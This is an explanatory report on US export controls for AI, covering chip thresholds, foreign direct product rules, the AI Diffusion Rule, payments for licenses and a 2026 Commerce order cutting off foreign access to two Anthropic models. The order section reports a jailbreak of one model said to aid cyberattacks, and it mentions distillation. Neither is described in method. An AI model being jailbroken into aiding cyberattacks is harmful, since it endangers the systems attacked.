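Nvidia designed the H20 for China after the revision. The lower tier of the new limits starts at a TPP of 2,400 for chips with a density of at least 1.6, or at 1,600 for chips with a density of at least 3.2. The H20 has a TPP of 2,368 and an area of about 814 square millimeters, which gives a density of 2.9. It falls just below the TPP threshold in the first case and the density threshold in the second.

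The 2023 revision also extended the controls beyond China to most countries in three of BIS's groups of sensitive destinations. One of these, Country Group D:5, covers countries under an American arms embargo, including China. Companies headquartered in D:5 countries or Macau, and their foreign subsidiaries, now needed a license wherever they took delivery.

### Chips made outside the United States

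Nvidia designs its chips in California, but the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures them. A chip sent from Taiwan to China never enters the United States, and American parts may make up too little of it to trigger the 25 percent content rule. BIS controls such chips through foreign direct product rules. These rules make a foreign-made item subject to the EAR if it is the direct product of listed American technology or software, or if it comes from a plant whose essential equipment is itself such a product.

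When a Chinese company designs an AI chip and orders it from a foundry in Taiwan, the foundry has to check whether the chip meets the 3A090 limits and whether the foundry itself uses listed American software or machines that derive from American technology. Almost every advanced foundry uses them. If both conditions are met and the foundry knows that the chip is going to China, on its own or inside another product, it needs an American license, even though no American company is a party to the sale.

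The 2022 rule contained two other versions of the foreign direct product rule. One covered items for supercomputers in China, which BIS defined as systems capable of at least 100 petaflops (100 million billion calculations per second) at double precision, or 200 at single precision, within 41,600 cubic feet. The other covered sales involving 28 Chinese organizations already on the Entity List, including makers of surveillance software and several national supercomputing centers. BIS explained that conventional controls would miss many supercomputer parts because they are based on American technology but made outside the United States. BIS added more foreign direct product rules in December 2024, according to Cleary Trade Watch's *BIS Further Restricts Exports of Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Chips to China* (2025).

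### The AI Diffusion Rule and the control on model weights

In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, BIS greatly expanded the controls with its Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, usually called the AI Diffusion Rule. The rule required licenses for advanced chips worldwide, with exceptions for close allies, and limited how much computing power most other countries could buy. It took effect on January 13, but exporters had until May 15 to comply (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2025).

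The rule also created the first control on AI models themselves. A new entry, ECCN 4E091, covered model weights, the numbers a model learns in training and needs to run. JD Supra (2025) reported that the entry applied worldwide, but only to closed weights, which the developer has not published. The threshold was 10^26 operations of training computation. A foreign direct product rule extended the control to weights that a company trained abroad on advanced American chips.

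Model weights came closer than anything else BIS had controlled since 2018 to the "neural networks and deep learning" in the 2018 notice, but BIS does not appear to have used section 1758 to control them. It put its rule on them into effect before taking comments, and its public tally of section 1758 controls lists nothing after December 2024.

The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it was rescinding the AI Diffusion Rule, but legally it only stopped enforcing it. The text stayed in the regulations for another 18 months, which caused confusion because the rule had also moved older requirements to new places. Exporters asked, for example, whether the 2023 license requirement for companies with a headquarters or parent in China had lapsed too (Holland & Knight, 2026). In guidance dated May 31, 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) answered that it had not, because it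 was older than the AI Diffusion Rule. The entry for model weights was still in the regulations, unenforced, when Commerce cited section 1758 in its order on two AI models that June.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) formally removed most of the AI Diffusion Rule in November 2026, in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). The removal included ECCN 4E091, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), but BIS kept the worldwide reach of the foreign direct product rule for advanced chips.

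The November 2026 rule also added a license requirement for supplying advanced chips to any data center, anywhere, that the exporter knows will provide companies from D:5 countries or Macau with computing power above a total TPP of 12 million, the equivalent of about 760 H200s. There is an exception for systems that recommend products or posts to users. BIS also added license requirements for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil because of the risk that buyers there would divert chips. It again put the rule into force on publication and took comments afterwards. The Bureau of Industry and Security's press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), credits the Treasury Department and the National Security Council with writing the rule, although the Act makes the Secretary of Commerce responsible for running these controls.

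### The H20 and the H200

The H20 was below every published limit, so in April 2025 BIS restricted it by letter. Nvidia told investors that it now needed a license to sell China the H20 or any other chip that matched its memory bandwidth or link speed. The 2023 limits used neither measure. The government cited the risk that the chips would end up in a Chinese supercomputer, a ground for is-informed letters that BIS had added in the 2022 rule. Three months later the administration assured Nvidia that it could resume shipments (Becher, 2025, *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*). The change needed no new rule because BIS could begin granting licenses.

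The H200 is almost seven times as powerful as the H20 by TPP. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), which took effect on January 15, ended the presumption that BIS would refuse licenses to send the H200 to China. BIS now decides case by case for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The exporter must certify that American customers will not have to wait for their orders, and that total shipments of the product to China and Macau will not exceed half of what it has shipped for use in the United States. An independent American laboratory must test samples from each shipment before export. BIS cited the general powers in sections 4812 and 4813 and the exemption from ordinary rulemaking. It had used the same part of the Act nine months earlier to stop the H20.

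Few H200s reached China. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reported, citing three people with knowledge of the matter, that Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, had pressed staff to speed up approvals. In July 2026 Kessler told a House committee that exports so far had been "minimal", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). The main obstacle by then was probably Beijing, which was refusing most deliveries to build up demand for Chinese chips. James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, reported limited shipments in August and said that each buyer was allowed up to 100,000 chips, most of which had to stay outside the mainland. On November 17 Nvidia announced that it would stop selling the H200 in China, even though it had American approval,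 according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026).

### Can the government take a share of the sales?

In August 2025 Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the U.S. government 15 percent of their revenue from sales of certain chips to China, including the H20, in return for export licenses. Section 4815 of the U.S. Code forbids charging a fee in connection with the "submission, processing, or consideration" of a license application. Nvidia told investors later that month that the government had not put the demand into any regulation.

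The defense of the arrangement begins with those three words. They describe what happens to an application before BIS decides on it, but the companies would pay only after BIS had granted a license and a customer had bought the chips. The companies had also agreed to the terms, and the Act gives the Secretary broad power to take other necessary action.

Under that reading, BIS could not charge $50 to process an application but could demand 15 percent of the proceeds for approving it, which would be odd. The ban applies to any fee "in connection with" the consideration of an application, and if BIS would not have approved the sale without the promise of money, the connection is hard to deny. The Secretary's catch-all power offers little support for such a demand, since it excludes anything that other law prohibits. Raising revenue is not among the Act's purposes for export controls, and a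 payment does not make a chip less useful to a foreign army.

The Constitution also forbids any "Tax or Duty" on articles exported from a state. In *United States v. United States Shoe Corp.* (1998), the Supreme Court struck down a harbor charge on exports that was a percentage of the cargo's value, because it did not fairly match the services that exporters received. A charge set as a percentage of chip revenue looks much the same. The government could answer that chips going directly from Taiwan to China are not exported from any state.

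The government used a different method for the H200. It collected a 25 percent tariff as the chips passed through the United States on their way to China, according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). The January rule fits this design, since it offers case-by-case review only for exports from the United States, while BIS still presumes that it will refuse shipments directly from Taiwan. BIS's license conditions include testing in the United States but no payment.

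A tariff is much easier to defend under section 4815's fee ban than the 15 percent arrangement, which seems hard to reconcile with the ban. The government charges the tariff under trade law when the chips arrive, and the importer owes it whatever happens to the license application, so it probably complies. But the tariff exempts chips for American data centers, so it falls mainly on goods passing through to foreign buyers and works much like an export tax, which leaves open whether it is constitutional.

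A court may never decide either point. The fee ban is one of the few provisions in the Act that may be clear enough to meet the *Changji* test, but a challenger must also show that the payment harmed it. Nvidia and AMD are the obvious challengers, but they had agreed to the payments to get their chips into China.

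## The 2026 order that applied the mandate to AI models

On Friday, June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic, an American AI company, an is-informed letter requiring it to get a license before giving any foreign person access to its two newest and most powerful models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The requirement covered foreign persons inside and outside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check the nationality of customers using the models over the internet, so within hours it shut both models off for everyone. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, called this the first time the government had enforced export controls to restrict access to an AI model.

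The dispute was about a "jailbreak", a way to get a model to do things its safeguards should prevent. According to David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, a partner that both Anthropic and the government trusted had shown that a jailbreak of Fable 5 could help someone carry out cyberattacks. Press reports identified the partner as Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. Sacks said officials had asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and had turned to export controls only after it refused. Anthropic said a tester had found a narrow jailbreak, which exposed a handful of minor vulnerabilities. It said the government had known about them before the release, and that other public models had them too.

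The public evidence does not settle which account is right. Lawrence (2026), in *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, reported that a senior official blamed the company's "recklessness" in responding to the government's concerns. But Rozenshtein also cited reports that the government had no plans for similar controls on other models with comparable cyber capabilities, which is hard to reconcile with the view that the capabilities themselves create the danger.

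Commerce eased the order on June 26 in a second letter, quoted in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026). The letter allowed Anthropic to provide Mythos 5 without a license to its own foreign staff and to a list of approved organizations and their foreign employees. Commerce lifted the remaining controls on June 30, according to *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (Miller, 2026). Most customers had been without both models for 18 days.

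BIS had sent many is-informed letters before, usually about particular buyers or about chips bound for China. This one differed in its breadth, which Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* called "unprecedented".

### Had the agencies identified the models?

Bloomberg published the private letter on June 16. The letter cited two authorities, according to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*. One was 50 U.S.C. 4817(b)(1), the part of section 1758 that lets Commerce impose interim controls by letter. That power covers only technology "identified pursuant to subsection (a)", meaning technology that several departments have picked out through a joint process that includes public notice and comment.

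No public record shows that the agencies had identified Fable 5, Mythos 5 or language models in general. BIS's public tally of section 1758 controls includes no AI model, but the omission is not conclusive because the tally lists rules, not letters. The agencies may also have reached a decision using classified information. Any comment period, however, would have been public, and Anthropic had released the models only shortly before the letter arrived.

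Commerce's best answer is probably the 2018 notice, in which BIS asked the public about neural networks and natural language processing, both of which describe a language model. Section 1758 requires the process to include a comment period but does not explicitly require a separate one for each technology. On this reading, the public had its chance to comment on AI more than seven years before the letter, so Commerce could act at once when a dangerous model appeared.

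BIS called its 2018 categories "representative" and asked how to find specific technologies within them, but it never announced an answer for language models. If a request for comments on natural language processing were enough to identify Mythos 5, it would also be enough to identify the translation program on a phone. BIS took a stricter view in October 2022, when it said it was not using section 1758 because notice and comment would take too long. If old requests for comment were sufficient, BIS could have relied on the ones it had issued on AI chipsets in 2018 and chipmaking equipment in 2020.

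The joint process raises a separate problem. In July 2026, BIS Under Secretary Jeffrey Kessler told the House Foreign Affairs Committee that the letter had not gone through interagency review and did not need to, S&P Global (2026) reported. He said that State, Defense and Energy review license applications, but that BIS does not necessarily consult them in the same way on is-informed letters. He also denied that a phone call had prompted the order, after a report that Amazon's chief executive had raised concerns with the White House. He said the order rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks, and that this work belonged to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, another part of Commerce.

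Kessler's reply answers the objection only for letters issued under the general powers. Section 1758 requires the departments to work together earlier, when they identify the technology. If they had done that before June 12, the letter needed no second review, but a risk assessment within Commerce does not meet the requirement.

The order might have survived a court challenge despite this defect. Commerce could have relied on its general powers, and under the *Changji* test a challenger would have needed to identify a clear and mandatory prohibition. The words "identified pursuant to subsection (a)" limit what section 1758 authorizes, but they do not forbid Commerce from sending a letter on some other basis.

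### The military-intelligence rule

The letter's second authority was section 744.22 of the EAR, which restricts exports for military-intelligence purposes in specified countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela. BIS can send a letter under this rule when it sees an unacceptable risk that someone will divert an item to such a use. The order covered every foreign person, including those with no connection to these countries or to military intelligence. According to Harvard Law Review, BIS did not explain in the letter which military-intelligence uses the models would serve.

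Commerce could defend the wider scope by citing the risk of diversion. People can open online accounts under false names or resell access, so a Chinese intelligence agency might reach the models through a customer in almost any country. This is a reasonable argument for looking beyond the listed countries, but it does not explain why the order restricted access by nationality, since American customers can resell access too. The argument is also weaker for Anthropic's foreign employees, because the company knows who they are and can supervise them. Commerce dropped the requirement for these employees two weeks later, at least for Mythos 5.

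Commerce would have had a stronger legal basis for a narrower order under the Act's power to control Americans' support for foreign military, security or intelligence services. It could have required Anthropic to get a license before serving such customers. That requirement would have done little to stop an unknown criminal from using a jailbreak, however, and the government's public complaint was about the jailbreak.

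### Is using a model an export?

Most of Commerce's case depends on whether Anthropic exported anything when it let foreigners use the models. Many business customers use a model through an application programming interface (API), which connects their software to the developer's. The customer sends a prompt to a server, often in the United States, which runs the model and sends back a reply. Rozenshtein thought the government's legal framework "facially plausible", but argued that the answer depends on whether the government was trying to control the weights, the outputs or any use of the running model.

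Model weights are the easiest to classify as technology under the EAR, because anyone who has them and enough computing power can run a copy of the model. Rozenshtein and Harvard Law Review agree that they probably qualify. But customers who use an API never receive the weights, so a control on them would mainly have affected Anthropic's foreign employees. Rozenshtein pointed out that some of those employees might have been the researchers Anthropic needed to fix the jailbreak. A lasting control would also have made it much harder for American AI companies to hire abroad. The unenforced entry for model weights on the control list would not have made a customer's prompt an export either.

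One theory is that the models' outputs were the controlled export. The EAR define "technology" as information necessary for the development, production or use of a controlled item. If a model gave someone in another country the know-how to make a controlled cyberattack tool, its reply could itself be controlled technology. Anthropic would clearly have sent that reply abroad, so this theory avoids the question of whether the customer received the model. But most replies contain no such information, so a ban on all foreign use would make sense on this theory only if Anthropic's filters could not separate the dangerous replies from the rest. The two sides disagreed about whether they could. Harvard Law Review objects that the letter named the two models but did not mention outputs or any controlled item that they might help someone build.

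The letter restricted "sending or taking" a model out of the country and the "release" of a model to a foreign person. Neither description fits a customer who sends a prompt and never sees the weights or source code. BIS has treated cloud computing as a service outside the EAR. In a 2016 rule, it also explained that briefly seeing an item is not necessarily a release, and that "theoretical or potential access" to technology is not a release because the technology is not revealed.

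Commerce's strongest reply relies on distillation, in which someone puts a huge number of questions to a model and trains another model on the answers. Anthropic has itself warned that Chinese laboratories, including DeepSeek, extract its models' abilities this way. If enough use of a model amounts to copying it, access starts to look like a transfer. Harvard Law Review compares distillation with reverse engineering object code, the form of a program that a computer runs. Programmers can, with a lot of work, recover source code from object code, yet the EAR do not treat giving object code to a foreigner in the United States as a deemed export.

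The comparison is strong for foreigners in the United States but weaker for customers abroad, because sending object code out of the country is still an export. For customers abroad, the better objection is that the model stays on its server. Distillation also seems a better reason to limit customers who send suspiciously large numbers of questions than to ban someone who asks for help with a cover letter.

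Anthropic could therefore have argued that it would comply with the letter by keeping the weights away from foreign staff, while its customers went on using the models. Few companies would have taken that risk, because BIS can fine a company for each violation, even an unknowing one, and Anthropic would have been answering many prompts from foreign users, each answer a possible violation. The June 26 letter suggests that Commerce did treat use of the models as an export, since it waived the license requirement for "deemed exports" to the foreign employees of approved organizations. Those employees were presumably going to use Mythos 5, not receive its weights.

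### Informational materials

Section 1758 also contains the Act's general limit on controlling informational materials. Paragraph (b)(4) bars Commerce from using the section to control technology described in 50 U.S.C. 1702(b), the part of IEEPA that protects "information or informational materials", such as books, films and news feeds. Harvard Law Review says IEEPA has this limit and the EAR lack it, but that comparison omits paragraph (b)(4), which applies the limit to any control based on section 1758.

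The exclusion arguably covers AI, because a model's reply is usually text and the statute protects information regardless of its format or how it is sent. A foreign user who asks Fable 5 to explain the causes of the First World War gets something much like an encyclopedia article.

The government would have several answers. The Treasury Department, which applies the exclusion to economic sanctions, limits it to materials that already exist, and a model writes its reply only after the customer asks. (This also helps Anthropic elsewhere, because a customer has at most potential access to replies that do not exist yet.) The exclusion also has an exception for exports that the government controlled for national security under the 1979 export law. Congress repealed those parts of the law in 2018, so the exception's present effect is uncertain. Even if replies are informational materials, the model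 that produces them may not be. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considered it unclear whether weights are speech but argued that any system for licensing them should include First Amendment protections.

Anthropic might also have relied on the EAR's exemption for published software, which Harvard Law Review considers a "plausible out". This argument seems weaker than the one about informational materials, because Anthropic had offered a service to the public but kept the software behind it secret. The exemption suits a model whose weights anyone can download, even though a developer loses control of the weights once it publishes them, as Khawam (2026) emphasized in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*.

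### The lawsuit and the bill in Congress

No court has ruled on any of this. On June 23, 2026, Legion LegalTech, an American company that had built its platform on Fable 5, sued the government in federal court in Washington. MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026) reports that Legion claimed a contractual right to use the model and argued that the order exceeded the Act. Legion asked the judge to vacate the order and signaled that it would seek an injunction, The Next Web (2026) reported. It also made the argument about informational materials in its complaint.

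Legion dropped the case, *Legion Legaltech, Corp. v. United States*, after Commerce lifted the controls. In Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, Shutzer, one of Legion's lawyers, said the case was about whether an agency could shut off commercial AI "without warning, without evidence, and without process". Legion might have struggled to get a ruling on that question. It would have faced the usual limits on suing BIS, and the government could have argued that the order never stopped an American company from using Fable 5 and that Anthropic had chosen to shut the model off for everyone.

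Congress could settle the question of remote access by statute. The Remote Access Security Act would extend the 2018 Act to cases where a foreign person uses an item under American jurisdiction over the internet or another network, according to Congress Docket's *Remote Access Security Act* page. Two Republican and two Democratic senators introduced a companion bill in December 2025. The House passed its bill on January 12, 2026, by 369 votes to 22, and the Senate referred it to its Banking Committee, according to The Lobby's *Remote Access Security Act* page. The House bill was still in committee in August 2026, according to PolicySoup's *Remote Access Security Act* page, and it will lapse if the Senate does not pass it before this Congress ends in early January 2027.

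Rozenshtein treats the House vote as a sign that existing law does not cover remote use, since the House would otherwise have had little reason to pass the bill. The vote is weak evidence, because one chamber's vote in 2026 cannot determine what Congress meant in 2018, and legislators sometimes pass bills to remove doubt about existing law.

BIS's November 2026 rule on remote access to chips requires a license to ship the chips to the data center, which is an ordinary export. It does not treat the use of a distant computer as an export. According to Morrison Foerster, data centers that already supply such companies must get a license within 90 days to continue, or "face future export restrictions". BIS cannot easily use the same method for an AI model, because the developer ships nothing to the customer.

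### A voluntary framework with a threat behind it

Earlier in June 2026, President Trump had issued Executive Order 14409 on advanced AI. It directed federal agencies to set up a voluntary framework under which developers could give the government access to powerful models up to 30 days before release. Developers and officials would also choose "trusted partners" for early access.

At the July hearing, Representative Ami Bera, a California Democrat, asked whether the government could compel the next AI laboratory to come forward. Kessler answered that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow the order's path. A company can still decline to take part, but it now knows it could lose most of its customers in an afternoon. Doubts about the letter's legality offer little protection, because the company would have to comply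 or risk penalties long before a court ruled.

Representative Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, objected that the government was increasingly making major policy through private letters to single companies instead of public rules that apply to everyone. Anthropic had made a similar complaint on the day of the order. It agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted a transparent, fair statutory process based on technical facts. Days before the letter, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for a power to block models that outside assessors found unacceptably risky, with safeguards against political favoritism.

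One argument for keeping some emergency power of this kind is that the government could not wait months for public comments if a newly released model made serious cyberattacks easy. But it is hard to know when the danger has passed. In CSIS's *Anthropic and the Export Control Dilemma*, William Reinsch, who once ran export controls at Commerce, predicted that Anthropic would add enough testing and defenses to satisfy the government, but warned that no such fix is permanent. He also warned that strict controls push foreign buyers toward other suppliers, as happened with satellites and night-vision equipment.

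By late July the framework was reportedly close to final, but *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models* (Hess, 2026) noted that it was still unclear which models the framework would cover and whether it was truly voluntary. The administration had not published it by mid-October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) described the arrangement as a de facto licensing system. By then, OpenAI had limited the initial release of another model, GPT-5.6, at the government's request. According to The Information, the administration was still refusing to release information about the framework in early November.
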